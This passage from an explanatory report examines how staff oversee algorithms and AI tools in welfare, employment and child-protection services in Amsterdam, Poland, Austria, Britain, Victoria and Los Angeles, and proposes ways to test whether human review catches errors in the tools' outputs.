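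Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and returned to its earlier process, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The AI ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

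In Amsterdam's pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, and caseworkers had disadvantaged the same groups. Bias alone was therefore a weak reason to prefer the caseworkers. The better reason was that the model led to more investigations without increasing the share that found problems.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by either result. She said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Welfare recipients had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demand for documents. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

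Amsterdam could also test its caseworkers the way it tested the model, by giving a sample of applications a blind second review and comparing errors across groups. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed publication several times by June 2025.

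## Poland and Austria: job-seeker profiles that staff were free to change

Employment services in Poland and Austria developed algorithms to help decide how much support to offer job seekers, whereas Amsterdam wanted its model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Both countries' rules let staff change the algorithm's result, but Polish clerks reportedly did so very rarely. In Austria, the regulator and the employment service litigated for five years, largely over whether the advisers or the algorithm would really make the decision.

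### Poland's three profiles

Poland began planning its system in 2012, when unemployment was 13.4% and more than two million people were registered as unemployed. Mazur and colleagues (2025), who compared Polish law with the algorithm that was supposed to apply it, report that job centres had very little to offer. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered people took part in an employment programme, such as training or a subsidised job. The law gave priority to groups at greater risk, but these made up about 90% of the unemployed, so local staff largely chose who got a place. The labour ministry had no direct authority over the local offices, but it could propose new laws and develop the offices' software, and it used both to regain some control over who got help.

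From 2014, clerks interviewed unemployed people using multiple-choice questions. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the system combined these answers with registration data. It scored 24 items from 0 to 8 and assigned each person to one of three profiles.

| Profile | Share of people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, and some other services if justified |
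| II | 65% | Job placement, counselling, training and subsidised work, if the office had the money |
| III | 33% | Very little, with most programmes closed |

People in profile II also had more obligations, and could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work. Nobody could appeal against a profile, and the ministry did not publish the scoring rules, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The main protection against a wrong profile was therefore the clerk's power to change it.

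### Why clerks seldom changed a profile

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres and carried out interviews for an October 2015 report, which it summarised in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016). People usually cite this research for the finding that clerks changed well under 1% of profiles. The usual explanations are that clerks had little time per interview, had to justify any change and trusted the computer.

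*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. It identifies four kinds of influence on how clerks supervised the algorithm: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology. On this view, automation bias explains at most part of how clerks supervised it.

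Policy may have mattered because changing a profile often achieved little. Suppose a clerk thought a man in profile III would benefit from a forklift course. Moving him to profile II would let him apply for one, but it would also expose him to sanctions, and the office might have no money for the course. If programmes still had room for only 13 of every 100 unemployed people, and all those places went to the 65 who were in profile II, four out of five people in that profile would not get a place. A clerk could reasonably decide the change was not worth the trouble.

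Niklas reports that some claimants also tailored their interview answers to get the profile they wanted. Someone who hoped for training had a reason to aim for profile II. Registration also brought free health insurance, so someone who wanted only the insurance was better off in profile III, which carried no duty to look for work.

Clerks had a similar opportunity, because they had to fit what a person said to one of the listed answers. A woman might say she would take a job in the next town "if the bus ran". A clerk who thinks she needs training could record that she is willing to travel, while a colleague could record that she is not. If the answer produces the profile the clerk wants, the clerk has nothing to override, as with the CANS scores that caseworkers raised to protect foster parents' pay. The number of changed profiles is therefore only a minimum for how often clerks used their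 own judgment.

### How Polish profiling ended

Panoptykon called the system discriminatory and opaque, and campaigned for a right of appeal. Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised it too. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that profiling violated data protection standards, and a later government withdrew the system in 2019. GISWatch, a series of civil society reports on technology and rights, describes the campaign as a successful human rights intervention.

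The tribunal ruled on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the profiles were any good. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the Algorithms Misleading?"), point out that outsiders often can't find out whether the statistics are sound or the data reliable, because access to algorithms is restricted.

Mazur and colleagues got access to the Polish algorithm and found that it departed from the law in ways that affected people's social and employment rights. They traced the problems largely to choices by the ministry and the employment services, rather than to programmers. A clerk checking whether a profile suited a particular person would have been unlikely to notice these departures from the law.

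### Austria's model of job prospects

Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, began developing its own tool, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), in 2016. It started a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to make the tool compulsory for advisers from January 2021. AMAS estimated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the information AMAS used, including age group, gender, education, health restrictions, caring duties, occupation, previous career and the local job market.

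The estimate put people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. People in the high group would get less support because the AMS expected them to find work soon, and those in the medium group would get the most. The low group would still have access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training, according to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) adds that the AMS would refer people in the low group to another facility.

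A lower estimate could therefore help or harm a job-seeker. If being a woman or over 50 reduced the estimate, the reduction could move someone from the high group to the medium group, which would bring more support, or from medium to low, which would rule out the costly training. To correct an unfair result, an adviser had to know both where the person's estimate fell and whether the model had raised or lowered it.

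The AMS promised that advisers would decide. They were to use the result as a starting point for a conversation, form their own view of the person's prospects and record any disagreement from the job-seeker. They also knew things that were not in the model, such as motivation, debt, addiction and housing. An adviser could take account of a welder's rare certificate, for example, which the model's three-level education scale did not capture.

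### Five years of litigation

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. One of its objections concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside it could enforce them. It also thought that shorter appointments might lead advisers to accept the computed value routinely.

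The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. The court held that clear instructions to advisers were enough to show that the decision was not fully automated. It treated whether the AMS made sure that advisers followed those instructions as a separate question.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that ruling in December 2023, two weeks after the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only supplied a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. But a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the EU court ruled that producing the score could itself count as an automated decision. The Austrian court applied the same reasoning to AMAS. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower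 court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight it carried, so it had to hear the case again.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, after looking more closely at the advisers' role. It called their involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", as quoted by PPC Land. Advisers always interviewed the person before deciding, could read an explanation of the classification, and could ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful result. The software could not overwrite a value that an adviser had corrected. Offices also tracked corrections so that managers could step in if advisers routinely accepted the computed value.

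The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court saw no sign that AMS advisers would do so despite their instructions and the controls. These safeguards are more substantial than a bare right to disagree, and several address problems described in earlier sections. But they only show how the AMS designed the process, and the reported findings don't include how often advisers in the pilot changed a value or whether they were right to.

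Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The AMS's victory had little practical value. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete its data and development work in autumn 2020, losing almost all of the about €2.5 million it had invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression calculations.

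### What a low override rate proves

Staff may rarely override a tool because it works well, because they defer to it or because they lack time. The first explanation is plausible in employment services. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites comparative studies in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers did. Staff who know this may be right to leave most results unchanged.

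The override rate limits the share of errors that staff can have corrected. If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases and staff change a share *r*, they can have corrected at most *r*/*e* of its errors. With 0.5% of cases changed, staff may have corrected up to half the errors of a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, but at most one in twenty if it is wrong 10% of the time. Estimates of future employment based on a few broad categories are unlikely to be right 99% of the time, so a rate this low suggests that most errors went uncorrected. That isn't necessarily the fault of the staff, because some errors can't be foreseen, such as when a well-qualified applicant falls ill the next month.

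"Wrong" should therefore mean that a careful second adviser with the same information and plenty of time would have chosen a different group. Later employment is a less reliable test, partly because a man denied specialist training over a low score may stay unemployed because he missed that training.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Checking only the cases that staff changed can be misleading. Suppose two offices each process 10,000 profiles and change 50, and 45 of the changes in each office are right. If the tool made 100 errors in the first office and 2,000 in the second, staff corrected 45% of the errors in the first but only about 2% in the second.

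| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles changed | 50 | 50 |
| Correct changes | 45 | 45 |
| Errors left among the 9,950 unchanged profiles | 55 | 1,955 |
| Errors expected in a sample of 200 unchanged profiles | about 1 | about 39 |

Only a review of the unchanged profiles can distinguish the two offices. A sample of 200 would be enough, provided the reviewers do not see the original profile.

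It would also help if advisers recorded their own view before seeing the computed result. If they already agree with the tool in 990 of 1,000 cases, they have little reason to override it. If they agree in 700 cases beforehand and 995 afterwards, they have switched to the tool's result in 295. A blind second review of those 295 could show how often they were right to switch. This comparison comes close to the question the Austrian courts faced, because a score is decisive to the extent that people would have chosen differently without it.

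Records of time per case are useful but ambiguous, since an adviser may confirm an obvious result in seconds. An employment service could instead give randomly chosen advisers longer appointments. If those advisers changed more profiles, and most of the changes were right, lack of time had been part of the problem. The service could similarly test whether having to justify changes in writing discourages advisers from making them, by dropping that requirement in some offices.

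None of this shows whether staff would notice if a good tool broke down. Hotline staff in Allegheny County compensated for many wrong scores during a software fault, but an employment service could test its staff without waiting for a fault. It could add deliberately wrong results to practice files, or to live cases if it corrected them before they affected anyone. Suppose advisers see 40 such errors. If they correct 35 of them while changing 0.5% of ordinary results, they are probably paying attention and the tool is probably good. If they correct only three, even with long appointments, it is more likely that they are deferring to the tool, or they may find disagreeing too much trouble.

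The planted errors have to be realistic. A recent qualification missing from the record is a fairer test than a surgeon classified as unskilled, which any adviser would notice. Advisers who know about the test may also be more careful than usual while it lasts.

Counting overrides, as the Austrian offices planned to do, takes less work and can identify an adviser who never changes a result. But if managers treat a low count as a fault, advisers can protect themselves by changing a few borderline results each month, whether or not those results are wrong.

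## Generative AI in child protection and social care records

Clerks in Poland and advisers in Austria received one result per person, which they could accept or change. A social worker who uses an AI note-taking tool receives a page or more of prose, and any sentence in it may be wrong. A new social worker, a manager or a judge may later rely on that prose to learn what happened during a visit they did not attend.

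### From a home visit to a case record

Note-taking tools, often called digital scribes, record a meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template (Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). Some produce documents that already fit a public body's systems, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. The social worker then reads the draft, corrects it and approves it as the official record. Parker (2025), in an article also titled *Transcribing trust*, names two of the tools used in British public services: Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, a government tool for councils.

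An invented visit to a mother and her partner, Dean, shows how errors can enter at each step.

| Step | What happened in the room | What the draft contains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The mother flinched when Dean came in | Nothing | Omission |
| Transcript | "I wouldn't leave them with Dean" | "I would leave them with Dean" | Misheard speech |
| Summary | "Some mornings I can't face any of it" | "Reports suicidal thoughts" | Invention |
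| Summary | "He's stopped drinking, apart from last weekend" | "Dean has stopped drinking" | Omission |
| Template | "I've rung you six times and nobody came" | "Mother is engaging with services" | Altered tone |

The social worker has a fair chance of noticing the false report of suicidal thoughts, because she would remember something so serious. The line about drinking is harder to catch, since it is close to what the mother said and reads well. The flinch made no sound, so it will enter the record only if the social worker adds it. Someone who edits a draft starts with what the tool included, rather than with what she remembers as she would if writing from scratch, and may not think to ask what is missing.

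Parker reports that newer speech recognition systems are far more accurate than older ones. That should reduce misheard words, but a summary has to leave out most of an hour's conversation however good the transcript is.

A social worker who approves an AI-drafted note on the evening of the visit can still check it against her memory. If she approves it later that week, after nine other visits, she has little to check it against unless the council has kept the recording.

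### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, published *Scribe and Prejudice?*, its report on AI scribes in social care, in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Councils had adopted AI scribes because of financial pressure, staff shortages and paperwork. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that 85 councils were using one such tool in early 2025.

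Staff generally liked the tools and said they saved time on administration, built better relationships with the people they worked with and had a better work-life balance. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) relays these findings and the Institute's warning of a "great risk" that inaccurate information would enter care records.

The most alarming errors were false warnings that someone had thought about suicide. Some reached official records, according to CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group. A false entry could count against a mother in a dispute over where her children should live. It could also lead a later social worker to spend a visit on a crisis that never happened.

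Staff differed greatly in how carefully they checked the drafts. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) reports that some spent minutes checking and others spent hours. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, although their views of the tools' reliability and of the human check "vary significantly".

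Interviews with 39 people can show that such errors happen, but not how often. They probably understate the problem, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and a social worker who spends three minutes on a draft will notice fewer than one who spends an hour.

Making the social worker responsible gives her a reason to check but no extra time to do it. She also doesn't control which tool the council buys, which headings the template contains or how many visits she has that day. Guidance has been slow to arrive, and NWAG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, an official report on children's social care in England, offered no specific resources on AI because the technology was changing so quickly.

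*The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* introduces two studies that Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned in 2025: a literature review by the Open University and an investigation by Rothera and Macdonald (2025) from Research in Practice. Social Work Today's *New research finds strong support for AI to ease social workers' workloads* (2026) reports that more than four in five respondents thought AI could ease workloads and improve wellbeing. That is good evidence of demand for the tools, but it does not measure how well they work.

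### The case for the tools

The best argument for note-taking tools is that they give social workers more time for work that only a person can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, as claiming that AI tools could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". A social worker who does not have to take notes during a visit can also watch the child and keep eye contact with the parent.

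Notes that social workers write themselves also have faults. A social worker who writes up three visits at nine in the evening will forget things, tidy up what people said and perhaps write down what she expected to hear. There is no recording to check her note against. AI tools therefore don't have to be perfect to improve the record, but somebody has to compare their notes with social workers' own to find out whether they do.

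How much time an AI draft saves depends on how the social worker checks it. If writing up a one-hour visit takes 50 minutes, a social worker who skims the draft for 5 minutes saves 45. If she compares it with the whole recording, she needs at least an hour and loses at least 10 minutes. She could instead read the draft the same day and replay only the parts about injuries, threats, self-harm and promises. If that takes 15 minutes, she still saves 35 and has a good chance of finding the most dangerous false statements, but she is unlikely to notice a fact that the tool left out from a part she didn't replay.

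A council that reports large time savings may therefore have staff who barely check the AI's output. Meanwhile, the UK government is encouraging more services to adopt AI. On 20 November 2026 it announced guidance for social care providers (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026).

### How often the summaries are wrong

Evaluations in social care have focused on productivity, according to Government Transformation. The Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

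One figure for the accuracy of AI summaries comes from the Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK and uses AI to summarise interviews with claimants. It checked 203 of these summaries and 45 failed, or 22%, with a margin of error from about 17% to 28% (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). The Home Office has not published the form its staff used to mark the summaries, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 had errors that could have changed a decision. A home visit is a different kind of conversation, with children interrupting and several people talking at once, so the failure rate there could be higher or lower.

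Some faults show up only when records are compared. Social Work Today mentions a study in which AI summaries of care records downplayed women's needs. A social worker who reads one woman's summary has no matching summary for a man to compare it with. A council could run the same record through the tool twice, changing only the person's sex, and look for differences.

Researchers can check AI advice about benefit rules against a known right answer, but they can check a note of a visit this way only if someone keeps a recording. With families' consent, a council could record 200 visits and have social workers write up half of them unaided and half from AI drafts. Readers who did not know which notes were which could then compare each one with its recording and count the false statements and missing facts. This would also measure the error rate of unaided notes, which is needed to judge whether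 the tools make records better or worse.

Families could do some of the checking too, because they were in the room. Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the AI summary that the decision maker reads. If a council sent the approved note to the family, a mother could point out that she had never mentioned suicide. Sending the note would take little effort, but a frightened parent might not dare to object, and Dean has no reason to mention that the note leaves out last weekend's drinking.

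Attitudes to the tools vary among the people they affect. Meers and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England that compared human-reviewed notes with unreviewed ones. They sorted the respondents into "enthusiasts", "cautious adopters", "pragmatists" and the "resistant", so a council should expect some people to refuse to be recorded.

### A child's doll in a court report

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria drafted a report for the Children's Court with ChatGPT, a public chatbot that the worker's agency had not chosen. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and where the child should live. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

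Police had charged the child's parents with sexual offences, though not against the child. The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Later it listed the same doll as a strength of the family, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also referred to "alleged misconduct" and praised the parents' care and support.

The doll seems to have been real, but ChatGPT's draft took it out of context and presented evidence of danger as evidence of good parenting. A reviewer who checked only whether the child had toys would have found nothing wrong. To see the problem, a reviewer had to compare the two passages.

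The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the inadequate risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision by the department or the court.

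The manager's signature added little protection here. The lawyer probably had the advantage of coming to the report fresh and being used to reading documents as evidence that someone may challenge. The American spelling, overblown phrases and sentences that made no sense were also signs of AI use. A current model would probably leave fewer such signs, so a lawyer today might have to detect the bad reasoning without them.

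The worker wanted to save time and to turn bullet points into professional-looking paragraphs. The worker denied entering anyone's personal details. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, partly because names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT and because colleagues described demonstrations that used clients' names. Details about the child and the parents had therefore gone to OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT.

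### Searching for other AI-written records

The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. ChatGPT use in these cases is suspected but unproven. Reviewers often could not tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from the poor practice they had also found in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed. The department judged that none of the documents in these cases misrepresented the risk to a child as badly as the court report had. OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

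One of the nine described a family home with a "thick layer of dust", mildew in the bathrooms and overflowing "trash cans". The American wording made the reviewers suspicious. But nobody can tell from the passage whether a caseworker saw the mildew or the chatbot added it to a note about a messy house. A court could take such details as evidence of neglect.

Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department's logs recorded the visits but not what anyone typed. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

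At the time of the court report, the department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules on generative AI. It had run sessions on the risks, but only for managers. In October 2023 it issued guidance telling staff not to enter case information, but also to weigh the risks and benefits themselves. OVIC decided that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

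### The order to block AI tools

In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using such tools in their work. The department also had to block 15 named services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and keep looking for new ones to block. It had to keep the blocks in place from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 and report on its progress every six months. It could apply to have parts of the order lifted early if it had evidence that its other safeguards worked.

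The department accepted the order but called the case an isolated incident. It also said that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to write content for sensitive matters. OVIC replied that the investigation had found staff doing this.

Blocking chatbots is easier to enforce than careful checking, and it suited an agency that could not see what its staff were typing. But it does not remove the workload that makes chatbots attractive, and a block on the office network cannot stop staff from using private phones. The list of tools the agency had to block also left out AI features in common search engines.

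Separately from the order, OVIC's guidance is that Victorian public bodies should ensure staff do not enter personal information into public chatbots, because doing so would probably break privacy law. The order's end date therefore did not make it acceptable to paste in a family's details. OVIC's newer guidance from June 2026, *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), covers tools that an agency buys and runs in a secure environment.

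A secure tool would have kept the family's details away from OpenAI, but it could still have produced the same sentence about the doll. In its reply to the investigation, the department acknowledged that insufficiently checked output from "even secure and sanctioned" tools could threaten the quality of its records.

### AI summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps lists of almost 110,000 people who are barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers in this field must by law refer staff who may pose a risk. According to DBS guidance, a referral can include minutes of disciplinary hearings, witness statements, social services records and details of police involvement.

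In October 2026 the DBS published an official record of its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. One model searches the evidence, another captions images, and a third writes a summary with a citation for each point. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal for triage. The caseworker still has to review the evidence and make the decision.

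About 16 triage caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. If they work 21 days of seven and a half hours and do nothing else, they can spend an average of at most 2.1 hours on each case. The DBS used files of up to 60 pages in one stage of testing. At two minutes a page, a 60-page file would take two hours to read, leaving about six minutes to decide what to do.

Shorter files would leave more time, and these caseworkers have far longer per case than the Colorado teams that screened a report in about 12 minutes. It is therefore realistic to require them to read the evidence for many referrals. But a caseworker who has fallen behind can save an hour or more by reading only the summary and the pages it cites.

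### Omissions that citations do not reveal

In an invented example, a referral concerns a teaching assistant whom a school dismissed for shouting at a pupil. On page 41, in the minutes of the disciplinary hearing, a colleague mentions "that business at his last school", meaning an earlier complaint that he had hurt a child. The search misses the page because the phrase contains no word such as "injury" or "allegation". The summary therefore omits the complaint, but it describes the shouting accurately, with five correct citations. A caseworker who checks all five will find that each supports the text, and may close the case.

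The DBS record lists inaccurate summaries and excessive trust in them as risks, along with safeguards against these risks. Only some of these safeguards could detect the missing page.

| Planned safeguard | What it can detect | Would it reveal the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A statement that its source does not support | No, because a missing fact has no citation |
| Automated grounding and reasoning checks | A statement that goes beyond the passages the search found | No, because the search did not find page 41 |
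| Mandatory review of the source material | Any error | Yes, if the caseworker reads the whole file |
| Quality assurance on a sample of cases | Any error in those cases | Yes, if the reviewer reads the whole file |
| Training, guidance and management oversight | Nothing directly | Only if they lead staff to read more of the file |

The main weakness of the automated checks, as Illingworth points out, is that a summary can miss a page entirely and still pass them. He also objects that the DBS responds to excessive trust in the tool by telling people to trust it less. That is a little unfair, because the record also includes quality assurance. But every measure in the table that could find page 41 depends on a person reading that page.

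Good citations can make a summary seem more complete than it is. Suppose a file contains 12 important facts, and the summary includes 10 of them, all correctly cited. All of the summary's statements are supported (10/10, or 100%), but it includes only 83% of the important facts (10/12). A reader can work out the first figure from the summary and its citations, but must read the whole file to work out the second.

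The barring process is also better at exposing false statements than omissions. If the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and allows eight weeks for a reply, so a teaching assistant can object if the summary wrongly accuses him. But if the summary leaves out the earlier complaint and the case stops at triage, he has no reason to mention the complaint, and the pupils at his next school do not know there was a case.

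The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases and roughly 140 real ones. According to Illingworth, it has not published an accuracy figure. Even a careful test of 140 cases could miss a rare fault. If the tool left out something serious in 1% of files, a sample of 140 would have about a 24% chance (0.99¹⁴⁰) of containing no such file, yet in normal use the fault would affect about 12 referrals a month. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such file, but to notice the omission, reviewers would need to list the important facts in each file before opening the summary.

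As with the Colorado risk scores, it could matter whether caseworkers form their own view before they see the tool's summary. Reading the evidence first would make the summary's omissions less harmful, but the tool would then save hardly any time. The DBS could test both orders on old cases by hiding the summary from half its caseworkers until they had written down the main concerns.

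## Benefits staff with AI advice: trials in Los Angeles and Colorado

Researchers have tested AI advice for benefits staff more rigorously than AI-written case records. A trial in Los Angeles measured what caseworkers did with good and bad suggestions about food stamps. A trial in Colorado tested a tool that drafts questions for people claiming unemployment benefits.

### Simulated chatbots in Los Angeles

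*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied caseworkers at non-profit organisations who help people apply for food stamps. These caseworkers advise clients on a dozen or more programmes, so they are unlikely to be expert in all of them. They do not decide claims, but bad advice can still do harm, since a family told that it does not qualify may never apply.

The researchers began with federal records of the mistakes state agencies made in food stamp cases between 2017 and 2022. They had GPT-4, a language model, draft questions on the same subjects. Specialists who had audited such cases revised the questions, and two of them confirmed each answer. This produced 770 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each. One asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Among adults, only those who are over 60 or disabled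 can, so a chatbot that overlooks the client's age can give the wrong answer.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers with an average of about four years' experience each answered 45 of these questions. The researchers randomly assigned 31 to work unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers decided in advance which would be right and which wrong, using the most plausible errors for the wrong ones. This produced ten simulated chatbots with accuracies from 53% to 100%. The results should stay useful longer than those from a test of any one product, because they show how staff respond to a given level of accuracy.

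Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were deliberately difficult, and guessing would have scored 20–25%. Poor chatbots raised the score by 8 percentage points and excellent ones by 27. The second column below gives the average accuracy of the suggestions across the caseworkers in each group.

| Chatbot | Average accuracy of its suggestions | Caseworkers' score |
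|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Poor (53–73% accurate) | 63% | 57% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 87% | 73% |
| Excellent (96–100%) | 98% | 76% |

In all three groups, caseworkers would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, and the gap was widest with the most accurate chatbots. Once a chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, further improvements barely raised caseworkers' scores, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On the hardest questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and only 65% with a chatbot that was always right.

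### Why good advice went unused

Caseworkers scored 76% on a multiple-choice test with help from a nearly perfect chatbot. Since any answer that differs from a correct suggestion is wrong, this score means they rejected about a quarter of the chatbot's suggestions, almost all of them correct.

Gosciak and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of trust. The caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they followed poor chatbots about as often as excellent ones. On average, they reported using about 70% of the suggestions.

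Someone who follows about seven in ten suggestions, regardless of quality, will reject a lot of good advice from an excellent chatbot and accept a lot of bad advice from a poor one. The same habit can therefore cause both under-reliance and automation bias. Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would reduce under-reliance but increase automation bias, unless they also had some way to recognise wrong answers.

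Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. Most caseworkers got these right without help, but a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut the share of correct answers by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers who knew enough to answer correctly accepted the chatbot's answer instead.

The suggestions did not save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, even though getting a suggestion required no typing. In ordinary work, a caseworker would also have to write the question and perhaps rephrase it.

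### How accurate a chatbot must be

These results make it possible to work out when a chatbot does more good than harm. Suppose that staff answer a share *c* of questions correctly on their own, *r* after a correct suggestion and *w* after a wrong one. If the chatbot is right in a share *a* of cases, staff who use it can expect to score *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*. This is better than working alone when

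*a* > (*c* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

The three scores used to calculate the break-even point must come from the same questions. The test used 89 different questions, but the researchers showed wrong suggestions on only 35. On those 35, caseworkers scored 38.0% alone, 72.8% after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one, so the break-even point is (38.0 − 18.5) / (72.8 − 18.5), or 36%.

Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right by themselves, so a bad suggestion often just replaced one wrong answer with another. A chatbot that is wrong more often than right could therefore still help on these questions. One that was right half the time would raise their score to about 46%.

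The better-known figure of 49% for unaided staff comes from the whole test, which included easier questions on which nobody saw a wrong suggestion. Combining it with the other two figures therefore gives an incorrect break-even point of 56%. Wrong suggestions would seem to lower scores by 30.5 points, but 11 of those points only reflect the greater difficulty of the 35 questions.

The aided and unaided groups answered similar sets of questions, so for the whole test one can compare their total scores instead. On average, each extra point of chatbot accuracy added 0.57 points to the caseworkers' score. Extending that trend to lower accuracy gives a break-even point of about 48%, just below the accuracy of the worst chatbot in the trial. This is higher than 36% because staff have less to gain from help with easier questions.

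The effect of difficulty is clearer when the 35 questions are divided up. The changes below come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Questions | Change after a wrong suggestion | Change after a correct one | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | −45 points | +11 points | about 80% |
| Medium (11) | −31 points | +25 points | about 55% |
| Hard (20) | −9 points | +45 points | about 16% |

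These figures are rough. Only four questions counted as easy, and the gains from correct suggestions on easy and medium questions were not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the unaided group did on them, and only about 16 people in that group answered each one. Some questions will have counted as easy because those people were lucky, which exaggerates the differences between the rows.

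An office buying a chatbot can't use the Los Angeles break-even point without testing its own staff. In a hypothetical office, specialists score 85% alone, 92% after a correct suggestion and 40% after a wrong one. They would need a chatbot that was at least 87% accurate to do better than they do alone. One that was 85% accurate would make them slightly worse, although it would help the Los Angeles caseworkers a great deal.

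The formula also weights all mistakes equally. An eligible family told not to apply may lose hundreds of dollars a month, while an ineligible family told to apply may lose an afternoon. An agency could give more weight to the more harmful mistakes, which would raise the break-even point if the chatbot tended to make them.

### Attention and outside sources

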